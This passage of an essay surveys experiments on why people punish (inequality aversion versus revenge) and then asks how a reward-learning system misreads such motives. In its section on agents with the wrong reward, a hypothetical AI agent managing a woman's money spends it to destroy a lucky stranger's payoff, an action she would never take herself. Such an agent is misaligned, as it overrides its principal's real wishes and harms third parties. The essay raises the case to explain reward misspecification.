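The bottom row is a serious problem for inequality aversion. A participant with 100 points who faces a player with 120 can remove 30 for free and finish 10 ahead. In the Fehr and Schmidt formula, this raises the participant's utility by 20α − 10β, which is positive for anyone with an α above zero because β is never larger than α. Under the distribution that Fehr and Schmidt suggest, 70% of people should do it. Only 18% did, about the same share as when the other player was level or behind.

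But when the other player had taken the points, being behind raised punishment from 47% to 75%. When the other player had merely destroyed points, the increase was smaller and not statistically significant, though with about 33 people in each destruction condition, Marczyk could easily have missed a real effect. The gaps also differed in size, because a theft moves the payoffs apart by 40 points and harmless gain or destruction by only 20. Still, participants' moral ratings support his reading. On an immorality scale from 0 to 4, they rated destroying points 1.75, taking them 1.15 and gaining them harmlessly 0.30, and the ratings didn't depend significantly on who ended up ahead.

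In *Punishment is strongly motivated by revenge and weakly motivated by inequity aversion*, Deutchman, Bračič and colleagues (2021) tested a much larger sample of 2,426 Americans and registered their plans in advance. Deutchman described the design in The Conversation's *The urge to punish is not only about revenge*. In one version, a player could steal from the other. In another, a player could give the other some money at no cost to themselves, and if they refused, the money disappeared. Victims punished theft, as expected, but people were also more likely to punish when they had less than the other player, even if no theft had occurred.

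This is better evidence for inequality aversion than Marczyk found, but refusing someone a free gift is itself somewhat unkind. It leaves the other person worse off than they could have been, and the refuser gains only a better relative position. A refusal may also seem meaner when the other person is already poorer. Marczyk's lucky player, by contrast, deprived nobody of anything. That difference could explain the conflicting results, but so could the sample size, since a weak effect is hard to detect with 35 people in a group.

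### Which strategies do people follow across six games?

These experiments all compare averages, which can't show whether each person has several motives or different people have different ones. The steal-and-punish games address this by having each participant make twelve decisions. Claessens and colleagues defined nine strategies, each with a particular pattern of punishment, and counted how many of their 2,010 participants matched one exactly.

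| Strategy | Whom it punishes | Punishments in twelve decisions | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never punish | Nobody | 0 | 873 |
| Avoid disadvantage | Thief in Game E | 1 | 129 |
| Egalitarian | Thieves in Games E and F | 2 | 136 |
| Seek advantage | Thieves in Games B and C | 2 | 2 |
| Deterrent | Thieves in Games A, B, D and E | 4 | 15 |
| Revenge | Thieves in Games A to E | 5 | 11 |
| Norm-enforcing | Thieves in all games except C | 5 | 24 |
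| Antisocial | Only those who didn't steal | 6 | 0 |
| Competitive | Everyone, except in Game D | 10 | 4 |
| No match | | | 816 |

About 43% of participants never punished. Among those who matched a punishing strategy, 265 followed one of the two that reduce inequality and only 11 followed the revenge strategy. The revenge, deterrent and norm-enforcing strategies together accounted for only 50. Claessens and colleagues conclude that egalitarian motives fit most people's punishment better than a wish to change others' behaviour.

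However, the result doesn't support the standard formula. Fehr and Schmidt's suggested distribution of α implies that at least 40% of people should punish in Game E and nowhere else, but only 6% did. The 136 egalitarians also paid to punish in Game F, where a self-centred onlooker would never pay. If they care about equality, they care about equality between other people, which the formula omits. Claessens and colleagues also found that more prosocial participants were more likely to follow the egalitarian strategy, while Americans with more authoritarian views were more likely to punish to avoid disadvantage. The two strategies may therefore have little in common besides their effect on the payoff gap.

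It's also easier to match some strategies than others. Someone who avoids disadvantage needs to punish only once, while an avenger needs to punish five times, at a possible cost of 10 pence each. Claessens and colleagues reply that some strategies are costly by nature, and that they reduced the difference by paying participants for only one randomly chosen game. They add that the cheap strategies aren't always common or the expensive ones always rare. The table supports this, since only 2 people sought an advantage, even though doing so takes two punishments, the same number as the egalitarian strategy.

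They also say that few participants agreed that they would have punished if it were free. This reply is weaker, because 72% of the never-punishers, the largest category, agreed to some extent. Many never-punishers may therefore want to punish but not at this price, and nobody knows which motive they would have shown at a lower price.

Careless mistakes can't explain the ratio either. Someone who never punishes but slips once, on the theft in Game E, will look like a person who avoids disadvantage. Claessens and colleagues estimate that people slip on about 3% of decisions. At that rate, roughly 27 of the 129 people who exactly match this pattern could be never-punishers who slipped. At 5%, the rate assumed in their main analysis, the number would be 46, so at least 83 people would remain. A never-punisher would almost never make the two slips needed to look egalitarian.

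The definitions matter more. To count as an avenger, a participant has to punish in Game C, where a computer caused the loss. Someone who only retaliates against deliberate harm will skip Game C and match the deterrent strategy instead. Someone who punishes every theft in all six games matches none of the strategies, because the revenge strategy leaves out Game F and the norm-enforcing strategy leaves out Game C. Claessens and colleagues report that this was one of the common patterns among the 816 people they couldn't classify. That group is 72% of everyone outside the never-punish category, so the exact matches describe a minority of punishers.

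People with mixed motives can also end up in the wrong category. Suppose harming a thief is worth 6 pence to a participant, and closing a gap is worth a quarter of a penny to her for each penny she is behind. In Game E, punishing is worth 11 pence to her, 6 from revenge and 5 from closing the 20-pence gap, so she pays the 10-pence fee. In Games A to D, she gains nothing from closing a gap, so she keeps her money. Her choices match the avoid-disadvantage strategy exactly, but she wouldn't have paid in Game E without the desire for revenge.

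Game F is just as ambiguous because it combines a third-party victim with the biggest payoff gap. An onlooker who fines the thief may want to reduce that gap or to punish someone who broke a rule. Another common unclassified pattern was to punish the thief in Game F and nobody else. When Claessens and colleagues added this pattern to their statistical model as an extra strategy, support for the egalitarian strategy fell.

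### The statistical model behind the percentages

Exact matching throws away everyone who made a single mistake, so Claessens and colleagues also estimated how common each strategy is with a latent-strategy model. "Latent" means that nobody observes the strategy directly and the model has to infer it from the choices. They included the nine strategies and a tenth that punishes at random. The published formula is

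P(person i punishes in decision j) = Σ p_s·q_sj, with the sum running over the ten strategies.

Here p_s is the share of people who follow strategy s, and q_sj is the probability that someone following it punishes in decision j. This probability is 0.95 where the strategy calls for punishment, 0.05 where it doesn't, and 0.5 for random choice. Fitting the model finds the shares that make the observed decisions most plausible, starting from the same assumptions about every strategy.

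The formula mixes the strategies separately for each decision. Taken literally, it lets a person be an egalitarian in Game E and an avenger in Game A, and it treats their twelve decisions as unrelated. To keep each person on one strategy, the model should multiply the probabilities of that person's twelve choices under each strategy before averaging:

P(all twelve choices of person i) = Σ p_s·Π P(choice in decision j, given strategy s)

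The difference matters because the published version uses only the total number of punishments in each decision. Imagine 100 people, 80 of whom never punish. In one population, the other 20 are 10 norm-enforcers and 10 people who avoid disadvantage. In another, they are 10 deterrent punishers and 10 egalitarians. If nobody makes mistakes, both populations produce 10 punishments of thieves in each of Games A, B, D and F, 20 in Game E, and none in Game C. Nobody could use the totals to distinguish the two populations, however many people took part. Individual decisions make it easy, because everyone who punishes in Game F also punishes in Game A in the first population, while nobody punishes in both games in the second.

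The model's estimates look odd beside the exact matches. The model ranked never punishing first and the egalitarian strategy second, followed by norm enforcement and seeking an advantage. Yet only 2 people had matched the advantage-seeking pattern, and avoiding disadvantage, which 129 people had matched, didn't stand out in the estimates. Mixing strategies by decision rather than by person could produce this discrepancy. The code, which Claessens and colleagues have published, may differ from the printed formula, and they report that their model recovered the right frequencies from simulated data for 100 people. But unless the code keeps each person on one strategy, the exact counts are better evidence than the model's percentages.

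Their comparison of punishment rates doesn't depend on the strategies. A theft multiplied the odds of punishment by about 7, and the odds were about 11 times higher when the theft created inequality, as in Games E and F. Harm mattered to participants, even though few followed the revenge strategy exactly.

After the study, 38% of participants said they hadn't believed that their decisions affected anyone's money. Claessens and colleagues answer that people behave similarly in games with real and hypothetical money. If this disbelief did matter, it should have made punishment feel cheaper, and so made expensive strategies such as revenge more common. It therefore doesn't explain why avengers were rare, but it does make the fee a less reliable measure of how much participants valued punishment.

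### Reducing the gap before people punish

*Inequality aversion and prosocial punishment* (Andersson, Testori and Lo Iacono, 2026) tests whether people punish free riders to reduce inequality. If they do, they should punish less when someone else has already redistributed the money. In a laboratory in Nice, 320 people played a single public goods game in groups of four. In half of the groups everyone started with 240 units, and in the rest the four players started with 43, 146, 251 and 520. Half of the groups of each kind then went through a round of taxes and transfers. Finally, each player received 60 more units to spend on punishment if they wished, and each unit spent took three from the person punished.

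The tax formula is y = (1 − τ)x + τx̄, where x is a player's money before tax, x̄ is the group's average and τ is the tax rate. The paper gives τ as 1.3, which can't be right if the tax is to work as Andersson and colleagues describe. Suppose nobody in an unequal group contributes, so the players still have 43, 146, 251 and 520. A rate of 1.3 would turn these into 299, 268, 237 and 156, making the poorest player the richest. Each player would also owe 130% of their money before receiving the transfer. The most likely explanation is a misprint, perhaps for 1/3, which would give 109, 177, 247 and 427, keeping the players in the same order and shrinking every gap by a third.

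Before the game, Andersson and colleagues measured inequality aversion with a series of choices about how to divide money with a stranger. They predicted that people with a stronger aversion would punish free riders more. But among participants with prosocial attitudes, those who cared more about equality than about the total punished slightly less, with a correlation of −0.17. With the more selfish participants included, there was no significant relationship. Neither unequal starting amounts nor redistribution significantly changed the total amount of punishment. People who said they were more inclined to return unkind treatment did punish more.

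These null results carry some weight because the experiment was big enough to detect a small-to-medium effect. But if the tax rate was one third, the redistribution left two-thirds of each gap for punishers to close, so it was only a partial test. Andersson and colleagues also suggest that a questionnaire about dividing money may not capture the kind of inequality aversion that leads people to punish.

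Andersson and colleagues found one exception. In the unequal groups without a tax, players spent about 3.1 more units on fining a free rider for every 100 units the free rider owned. With the tax, the figure was 0.7 and not statistically significant. They suggest that inequality aversion may lead to punishment only when inequality is severe. But they hadn't planned this comparison, and the interpretation depends on the tax rate. If the rate really was 1.3, the tax turned the poorest targets into the richest.

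Andersson and colleagues' definition of a free rider is also awkward in the unequal groups. They count anyone who contributed less than the group's average, so a player with 43 units could contribute everything and still be called a free rider. A player with 520 units who contributes less than the average keeps far more. People may have fined the rich for contributing a small share of their money, although this wouldn't explain why the tax made a difference.

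### Why do the studies disagree?

Much of the disagreement comes from what each experiment compares. If every condition involves a theft and only the payoff gap varies, the gap will look like the cause of punishment, and in these experiments victims did punish more when they were behind. If the experimenter varies the harm, or makes the fine unable to close the gap, harm will look like the cause. Both results can be true of the same people, as in Bone and Raihani's experiment, where participants responded to theft even when they weren't behind and responded more strongly when they were.

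If people punish less when punishment becomes more expensive, that doesn't by itself show that they were trying to make payoffs equal. When Bone and Raihani changed the ratio from 1:3 to 1:1, punishment of richer thieves fell from 34% to 10%, which fits a desire to close the gap. But punishment of thieves who weren't richer also fell, from 19% to 6%, and in those cases there was no disadvantage to remove at either ratio. A desire for revenge could also explain the drop, because people get less revenge for their money at 1:1.

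The offence matters too. A free rider lets down a whole group, and the cooperators in Falk and colleagues' experiment had just made the sacrifice that the defector avoided. A stranger who takes 20 cents from someone with a larger random endowment may seem less blameworthy, especially if the thief is still poorer than the victim afterwards. Some victims may be content to let a poor player keep the money, as Marczyk suggests. Such victims would punish rich thieves more than poor ones without wanting to punish wealth itself.

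Payoffs alone can't explain these results, because people punish thieves who have as much as they do or less, and some punish even when the fine can't change the gap. Pure retaliation can't explain them either, because people punish the same theft more when it leaves them behind the thief. That difference appears at 1:3 in the United States and India, and when punishment is free. It also fits the many people who punished in Game E but not in Game B.

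It is still unclear whether a gap provokes punishment when nobody has done anything wrong. Dawes and colleagues' results with random incomes suggest that it does, Marczyk's results with harmless gains suggest that it doesn't, and Deutchman and colleagues' results with refused gifts fall in between. Under the logistic choice rule, if being behind added a fixed amount to the utility of punishing, the increase from 47% to 75% after a theft would correspond to an increase from 14% to about 35% after a harmless gain, but Marczyk observed only 18%. With about 35 people in the group, this is far from conclusive, but it suggests that being behind matters mostly by making an offence worse.

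## What goes wrong if a learner assumes that people want equal payoffs?

A learner that models only one motive for punishment will misread anyone who punishes for a different one. These errors matter most when a machine acts on what it has learned. We can illustrate the problem with an invented person, because we can fix her motive in advance and check the learner's answer against it.

### A retaliator who looks inequality-averse

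Suppose that Rosa always pays the 10-pence fee when another player has deliberately taken money from her, and never otherwise. In the steal-and-punish games, she punishes thieves in Games A, B, D and E. She doesn't pay in Game C, where a computer causes her loss, in Game F, where the victim is someone else, or in any game when the other player does nothing.

A learner watches Rosa play Game E many times and fits the Fehr and Schmidt formula to her choices. Because she pays after a theft, her α must be above 0.5. When nobody steals, she leads by 70 to 50, and paying would change her utility by −10 − 20β. She doesn't pay, which is consistent with any β above −0.5. A learner that settles on an α of 1 and a β of zero therefore predicts every choice correctly, and the data contain no evidence of a mistake.

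The learner then predicts that Rosa will let the thief keep the money in Game A, because he is still poorer than she is after the theft. But she pays to punish him. Next, she meets a stranger who has 70 pence by luck while she has 50. The payoffs are the same as after a theft in Game E, so the learner predicts that she'll fine him. Instead, she leaves him alone because he has done nothing to her.

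Adding more games doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the learner also sees how Rosa responds to thefts in Games A and B, and can now choose a negative β. Since she isn't behind in either game, only a β below −0.5 can explain why she pays. The formula now fits her response to every theft in Games A, B and E, but it describes someone who enjoys being ahead. Such a person would also pay to cut a harmless partner from 30 pence to nothing in Game B, since that would put her another 20 pence ahead, but Rosa never does this.

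Also looking at how Rosa treats harmless partners doesn't solve the learner's problem. The formula assigns the same change in utility, −10 − 20β, to punishing a thief in Game A or B and to punishing a harmless partner in Game B or E. Rosa always punishes these thieves and never punishes these partners. If the learner sees the four decisions equally often, the best it can do under the logistic rule is to set β to −0.5, which predicts that she punishes thieves and harmless partners alike 50% of the time. If the learner keeps β at zero or above, as Fehr and Schmidt require, it has to treat her revenge in Games A and B as mistakes, and it wrongly concludes that her perfectly consistent behavior is erratic.

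No values of α and β can fit Game D, where paying costs Rosa 10 pence without changing the gap. With a consistency of 1 per penny in the logistic rule, the formula gives a probability of about 1 in 22,000 that she pays. Assuming she is less consistent raises this probability, but never above one half. The formula also can't explain why she pays in Game B but not in Game C, although both games have the same payoffs.

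### An egalitarian who looks vengeful

A learner can just as easily make the opposite mistake. Suppose Tom wants everyone's payoffs to be as equal as possible and will pay 10 pence for a clear improvement. In Game E he pays after a theft, because this changes the payoffs from 50 and 70 pence to 40 each, and he keeps his money when nobody steals. The learner has only a retaliation model, in which harming someone who harmed him is worth r pence to Tom. Paying after a theft then changes his utility by r − 10, so any r above 10 fits all his choices in Game E.

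| Situation | Rosa, a retaliator | Inequality model fitted to Rosa in Game E | Tom, an egalitarian | Retaliation model fitted to Tom in Game E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game E, theft | Pays | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| Game A, theft by a poorer player | Pays | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay | Pays |
| Game D, theft with a 1:1 fine | Pays | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay | Pays |
| Game F, theft from a stranger | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay | Pays | Doesn't pay |
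| Stranger richer by luck | Doesn't pay | Pays | Pays | Doesn't pay |

If the learner pools Tom's responses to thefts in Games A, B and D, it finds that he punishes one theft in four. The best-fitting r, about 8.9 pence if his consistency is 1 per penny, then gives him a 25% chance of punishing any thief. The learner concludes that Tom has only a weak desire for revenge on thieves. It underestimates how often he punishes richer thieves and overestimates how often he punishes others.

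Both kinds of people exist. Tom follows what Claessens and colleagues call the egalitarian strategy, and Rosa follows the deterrent one. In their experiment, about nine times as many people exactly matched Tom's pattern as Rosa's. Among these people, a learner would have been wrong more often if it assumed everyone was an avenger than if it assumed everyone wanted equal payoffs.

### What would an agent do with the wrong reward?

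Suppose an artificial agent manages Rosa's money and tries to maximise the reward the learner inferred from Game E, with an α of 1. When it meets the lucky stranger, it spends 10 pence of her money to destroy 30 of his, because the inferred reward is higher when they have 40 pence each than when she has 50 and he has 70. Rosa is left 10 pence poorer, and the agent has done something on her behalf that she would never have done herself.

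The agent may also ignore harm done by poorer people, depending on β. A learner can infer little about β from Game E, so it might borrow a value from Fehr and Schmidt, who assign a β of 0.6 to 40% of people. The theft in Game A costs Rosa 20 pence but shrinks her lead by 40, so it changes her utility by −20 + 40β. With a β of 0.6, this is a gain of 4 pence. The agent would then have no reason to punish the theft and some reason to help the thief.

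With a high enough α, the agent may even count it as a success when both people end up with nothing. If α is 3, the formula gives a value of −10 when Rosa gets 50 pence and the stranger gets 70, but a value of zero when neither gets anything. If the agent had no other way to improve Rosa's position, it would prefer to destroy both payoffs.

A learner could easily arrive at such a number. If it assumes a consistency of 0.1 per penny, ten punishments in a row in Game E favour an α of 3 over an α of 1 by about 21 to 1. The formula leaves out Rosa's real reason for paying, so the learner attributes the effect of that reason to α.

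These agents pursue the learned reward without restraint. Developers commonly penalise a system for moving far from its original behaviour during training, which limits the damage. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) sets out how an error in the reward grows as this restraint weakens. It splits the learned reward for an action into two parts:

r = w·q + (1 − w)·s

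Here q is how acceptable the action really is, s is a feature that earned reward in the training data but doesn't make an action acceptable, and w is the weight on q. After training, the probability of an action is proportional to its original probability times exp(r/λ), where a smaller λ means less restraint.

In Rosa's case, the spurious feature is equality of payoffs. Suppose that leaving the lucky stranger alone has an acceptability of 0.9 and fining him has an acceptability of 0.1, but only the fine makes payoffs equal. With w at 0.5, the fine gets a reward of 0.55 and leaving him alone gets 0.45. The difference is only 0.1, but a system that was equally likely to do either before training will fine him 52% of the time if λ is 1, 73% if λ is 0.1, and 99% if λ is 0.02.

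### Which errors does more data cure?

Seeing more of the same behaviour reduces errors from random slips and small samples, but not errors from a wrong model. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) uses one mathematical term for the error from a limited sample and another for the error from the learner's inaccurate picture of the situation. The paper deals with mistaken beliefs about a partly hidden environment rather than missing motives, but the same distinction applies to Rosa. More rounds of Game E would make the learner more confident in its prediction about the lucky stranger, even though the prediction would still be wrong.

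Observing her in other games helps only if the learner's model includes a term for retaliation. The learner can then shift weight from the payoff gap to that term, and well-chosen games can separate the motives. Without the term, new data only moves the error from α to β, and from β to the consistency parameter.

People may also still be learning how to get what they want, for example by finding out whether punishment stops a thief. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an observer who knows only that a person's choices get close to the best available over time, so that her average regret approaches zero. This observer can learn only which action she prefers in each situation. The observer can learn more if her choices approach the logistic rule, because she then chooses better options more often than worse ones. But the accuracy of the inferred reward depends on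 how often she encounters each situation. People seldom get the chance to fine someone who is merely lucky, so everyday behaviour may reveal very little about whether they would.

### Can a learner work out how people choose?

If a learner assumes the wrong link between motives and choices, it can't fix the error by inferring both the motives and the link from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function combined with a planner, which is whatever process turns the reward into behaviour, including all of the person's biases. Even if the learner knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, for any reward function some planner would produce that behaviour.

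Rosa might love revenge and choose sensibly. She might hate revenge and always choose what she likes least. Or she might value nothing and just behave this way. Each account predicts all of her choices. Armstrong and Mindermann add that an agent that makes no further assumptions can't protect itself by choosing cautiously. Whatever it does, its regret will be at least half the maximum possible under some possible reward function.

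Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. Reversing both the reward and the planner barely lengthens the description, so the account in which Rosa hates revenge is about as simple as the one in which she loves it. An account in which she values nothing is close to the simplest possible. This part of the argument is less certain than the theorem, because simplicity depends on the language used to write the description. The claim that any sensible account must be complicated is also an informal conjecture.

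Nobody would seriously conclude that Rosa hates revenge. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people rule this out with shared assumptions about reasonable behaviour, which observation alone can't supply. A learner therefore has to start with some assumption about how people choose. If it assumes that Rosa and Tom both usually do what they prefer, it can still treat their different choices in Game A as good evidence of different motives.

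### How much does a slightly wrong model matter?

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one discouraging result and one encouraging one. The discouraging result is that when people choose from a continuous range of actions, whatever the data and the learner's model, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes in every situation but whose reward the learner gets badly wrong. The squared error in the reward's parameters can exceed half its largest possible value. The proof uses a hypothetical person whose behavior is peculiar at precisely the actions in the data, and Hong and colleagues think such people are unlikely in practice.

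Their encouraging result needs a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as a reward parameter rises, an action that has become less attractive must never become more attractive again. The expected squared error is then at most

(2/c) × the average divergence between the person's behaviour and the model,

where c measures how sharply the log-probabilities of choices curve as the parameters change. Under this condition, a better model of people lowers the limit on the error.

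Hong and colleagues tested this with simulated biases, such as short-sightedness, and with recordings of ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game where the player lands a craft on a pad. The learner had to infer the pad's position from how people flew. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. As the learner's model of the players became more accurate, its estimate of the position improved, and small errors in the model never led to terrible estimates.

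This is good evidence that better models help when people pursue a known kind of goal clumsily, but weaker evidence about sanctions. In Lunar Lander, the learner has the right kind of reward, with one unknown number, and is wrong only about people's skill. In Rosa's case, the learner's reward lacks the term that drives her behaviour. The encouraging result's condition also fails in her case, because changing α or β in Game D doesn't change the probability of any choice, so c is zero and the formula sets no limit on the error. Hong and colleagues warn that relying on the limit where its condition fails could lead to catastrophically bad inferences that nobody notices.

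Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead ask what a learner gets wrong with unlimited data, when only the model can be at fault. They find that the standard models differ in what they tolerate:

- If the learner uses the logistic model, it will still find the person's best course of action as long as she takes the best actions most often and every other action occasionally. To rank all courses of action correctly, though, it can be wrong only about her consistency.
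- If the learner assumes that people always choose optimally, it has no guarantee under any misspecification.
- None of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount rate, meaning how much less a person cares about later rewards than about immediate ones.

The discount rate matters for deterrence. Suppose someone pays to punish a thief today in order to prevent thefts next month. If the learner assumes that she cares only about today, it has to conclude that she values punishment for its own sake. Skalse and Abate also show that even a correct model of how people choose can't guarantee that the learner will find the best behaviour once actions have different consequences. The consequences change in this way between Game B and Game D, where the same fee removes less from the thief.

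In that analysis, a learned reward is either right or wrong. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure how wrong it is, on a scale where zero means the learned and true rewards rank all courses of action identically. They conclude that very mild misspecification can produce very large errors.

They also object to how Hong and colleagues measured error. Doubling every reward changes the numbers a lot but leaves all preferences the same. Two sets of tiny rewards can also be numerically close yet rank all outcomes in opposite orders. Hong and colleagues also assumed that a single reward fits the data best, which is seldom true.

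The two groups disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Skalse and Abate show what can happen when no guarantee applies, but not how often it happens. Hong and colleagues show that natural biases did little damage in a few simple tasks. Neither result gives an error rate for sanctions. But Rosa's motive is ordinary, not contrived to fit the data, and it is enough to make a model that is perfect in Game E fail in Game A.

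### Do people punish language-model users for getting ahead?

With real people, nobody knows the motive in advance. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (Niszczota and Grützner, 2026) reports an experiment that a learner could easily misread. In the first phase, people counted emojis in five picture grids and earned 20 pence for each correct answer. Some could press a button to see a language model's answer. In the second phase, 491 people in the United Kingdom each had 40 pence and could spend it to reduce an earlier worker's bonus by 5 pence per penny. They made 13 such decisions, one of which counted. They knew how many of the five answers each worker had looked up or admitted to looking up.

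On average, they destroyed about 10% of the bonus of workers who had no access to the model. If the worker could use the model and the number of uses was visible, the share rose steadily with use:

| Answers looked up | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of bonus destroyed | 10% | 14% | 18% | 25% | 30% | 36% |

Niszczota and Grützner explain this partly by inequality aversion, citing Fehr and Schmidt, and partly by the belief that people should earn rewards through effort. But the amounts of money can't explain the rise, because every target had a perfect score and the same £1 bonus. If participants compared their 40 pence with that bonus, they were 60 pence behind, and the formula predicts that anyone with an α above 0.25 would pay until the two amounts were equal. If they compared total earnings, they were ahead by £2.65 to £2, and the formula predicts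 they wouldn't pay. Either way, the prediction is the same for someone who looked up every answer and someone who looked up none.

Inequality aversion can still explain the result if payoffs include effort as well as money. Someone who pressed the button five times got the same bonus for less work, and so was better off than someone who counted every emoji. People who want workers to be equally well off, taking effort into account, would punish more the more often a worker pressed the button, but so would people who disapprove of taking a shortcut. The experiment had no worker who got easier grids by luck, a comparison that would have separated low effort from a choice to avoid effort.

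Disapproval better explains some of the other results. Participants who rated the users as lazier also destroyed more of the users' money, although Niszczota and Grützner caution that participants may have adjusted their ratings to match what they had done. Participants who often used language models themselves increased their punishment less as workers' use rose, even though the payoffs and the effort saved were the same. Participants also destroyed slightly more when workers said they hadn't used the model (11.5%) than when the record showed they hadn't (9.7%), presumably because they suspected some workers of lying.

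The steady rise may be partly due to the design. Each participant judged all six levels of use, which encourages people to punish in proportion to use. The task was also artificial, and people may feel differently about help with writing or programming.

If participants punish language-model users because they want people to be equally well off, paying those users less to make up for the effort they save should end the punishment. If they punish because they disapprove of the shortcut, many will keep paying to punish users who earn less than everyone else. A learner with only a payoff term can't represent that disapproval, and an agent that relied on this learner might cut the users' pay and expect the hostility to stop.

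## Which reciprocity and retaliation terms does a model of sanctions need?

The inequality formula fails for Rosa because it omits what the other player did to her. A better model can keep the payoff gap and add terms for people's other reasons to punish. Each term changes the gain from punishing, which is the utility of punishing minus the utility of doing nothing. A term belongs in the model if people punish differently when an experimenter changes only the factor it represents and keeps the payoffs the same.

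### Harm, damage and intention

The simplest retaliation term is a product:

ρ·I·h·d

The harm the target did to the punisher is h, and the damage the fine does to the target is d, both in pence. The term I measures how intentional the harm was, from 0 for an accident to 1 for a deliberate act, and ρ (rho) is how strongly the punisher wants to retaliate. The punisher pays the fee if the product is larger than the fee.

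After a theft in Games A, B and E, the harm is 20 and the damage is 30, so Rosa pays 10 pence if her ρ is above 1/60. In Game D the fine removes only 10, which raises the threshold to 1/20. The term is zero in Game C, where nobody intended the harm, and in Game F, where she suffered none. If her ρ is 0.06, revenge is worth 36 pence to her in Games A, B and E and 12 pence in Game D, and this single value now reproduces all twelve of her decisions.

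The damage factor explains why Bone and Raihani's victims punished less at 1:1 than at 1:3 even when the thief hadn't got ahead of them. The term also grows linearly with the damage, so anyone who finds one unit of revenge worth buying should buy as much as possible. That was the most common choice among punishers in that study who weren't behind.

The evidence for the intention factor comes from a trust game by Crockett and colleagues. Two players each entrust money to a third, the trustee, and the experimenter multiplies it. Either the trustee or a computer then decides how much each player gets back. Players spent more to punish a trustee who chose to return nothing than to punish one when the computer made that choice. A model without the intention factor can't represent this difference, because the payoffs were the same.

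### Rabin's measure of kindness

Harm needs a benchmark. A thief takes 20 pence that the victim already had, but someone who offers 20 out of 100 in the ultimatum game hasn't taken anything. Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, compares what the other player gave you with what he could have given you:

kindness = (payoff given − equitable payoff) / (highest payoff − worst payoff)

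The equitable payoff is halfway between the highest and lowest payoffs the other player could have given you, excluding options where one of you could do better without the other doing worse. Kindness runs from −1 to ½. If you would accept any offer, the equitable payoff in the ultimatum game is 50, and an offer of 20 has a kindness of −0.3. In Game B, the other player can leave the participant with 70 or 50 pence, so the equitable payoff is 60 and theft has a kindness of −½. In Game C, he has no choice, so his kindness is zero. Rabin similarly notes that nobody is grateful for a favour from a person who had no alternative.

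Each player then maximises

own payoff + perceived kindness × (1 + own kindness)

If the other player has been unkind, the perceived kindness is negative, and being unkind in return makes the product less negative. Revenge can raise the product to zero at most, so a person who was badly treated never ends up happier than her money alone would make her.

The thief's kindness depends on what he expected to happen. Rabin doesn't say how much money a unit of kindness is worth, so suppose it is worth 15 pence. If the thief in Game B expected to go unpunished, his kindness is −½. The participant's utility is then 50 − 7.5 = 42.5 if she leaves him alone and 40 if she punishes him, so she leaves him alone. If he expected her to punish him, he knowingly chose 40 pence for her and 20 for himself over 70 for her and 30 for himself. Hurting them both has a kindness of −1. Her utility from leaving him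 alone falls to 50 − 15 = 35, while her utility from punishing is still 40, so she punishes him.

Both outcomes are equilibria, meaning that everyone's expectations are correct and nobody wants to act differently. In the hostile one, the thief steals to hurt a player who he expects will hurt him. Rabin uses another game to show that no theory in which utility depends only on actions can have two such equilibria. If the participant punishes, a unit of kindness must be worth more than 10 pence to her, and if she doesn't, it must be worth less than 20. Any value between 10 and 20 pence fits either choice, which makes it harder for a learner to infer the value from what she does.

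Another problem is that dividing by the range of payoffs removes the size of the theft. A theft of 20 pence and a theft of £20 both have a kindness of −½ if the thief's only alternative was to take nothing. The division also removes the size of the fine. The participant should therefore be as ready to punish in Game D as in Game B, but Bone and Raihani's results at 1:1 suggest otherwise.

### Reciprocity when players take turns

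Rabin's theory treats players as if they chose complete plans at the same moment. In a prisoner's dilemma where one player moves first, it therefore allows an equilibrium in which the second player cooperates whatever the first one does. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger (2004), in *A theory of sequential reciprocity*, find this implausible, because a player who has just watched the other defect has no reason to keep believing the other is kind. In their theory, players revise their beliefs after every move, and each choice must be the best one given their current beliefs. A punisher always moves after the offender, so a model of sanctions needs this correction.

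The theory's utility function adds Y × own kindness × perceived kindness to the player's own payoff, where Y is how much the player cares about reciprocity. It measures kindness in money instead of as a fraction. If the thief in Game B expected to get away with it, his kindness is 50 − 60 = −10. Punishing him has a kindness of −30, so the participant gains 300Y − 10 and punishes if Y is above 1/30. In Game D the threshold is 1/10. The reciprocity term here is the simple retaliation term with harm measured from 60 pence instead of 70.

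*Sequential Reciprocity in Two-Player, Two-Stage Games* (Dhaene and Bouckaert, 2007) tested the theory by asking players what they expected and what they thought others expected of them. About 80% of first movers chose what was best for their own payoff, what was best according to the theory, or both. Nearly all the others were kinder than the theory predicts. Second movers, who could punish, behaved fully in line with the theory. This supports the theory, but people who care very little about reciprocity and simply maximize their own payoff also fit it.

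The definition of kindness isn't settled either. In *Modelling Kindness*, Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger (2018) still prefer their own definition to Rabin's, but they accept that Isoni and Sugden found a flaw in it, and they propose a revision.

Falk and Fischbacher (2006), in *A theory of reciprocity*, judge an act by both its outcome and the intention behind it. In their model, an act is unkind if it leaves you with less than the player who did it. Its unkindness is the payoff gap multiplied by an intention factor, which is 1 for a deliberate act and a smaller number, ε (epsilon), when that player had no real choice. The utility of punishing grows with this unkindness multiplied by the damage to the target.

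This model predicts no punishment in Games A, B and D, because the victim isn't behind the thief in any of them. That is hard to reconcile with Bone and Raihani's study, in which 19% of victims punished such thieves at 1:3. But ε is still worth including, because it is a parameter that can represent either side of an unresolved dispute. If ε is 1, being behind matters just as much when nobody is to blame, as Fehr and Schmidt assume, while if it is 0, being behind matters only when someone caused it on purpose, which is closer to what Marczyk found.

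### Two models that don't need beliefs about beliefs

Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, assumes that people care about what kind of person they are dealing with:

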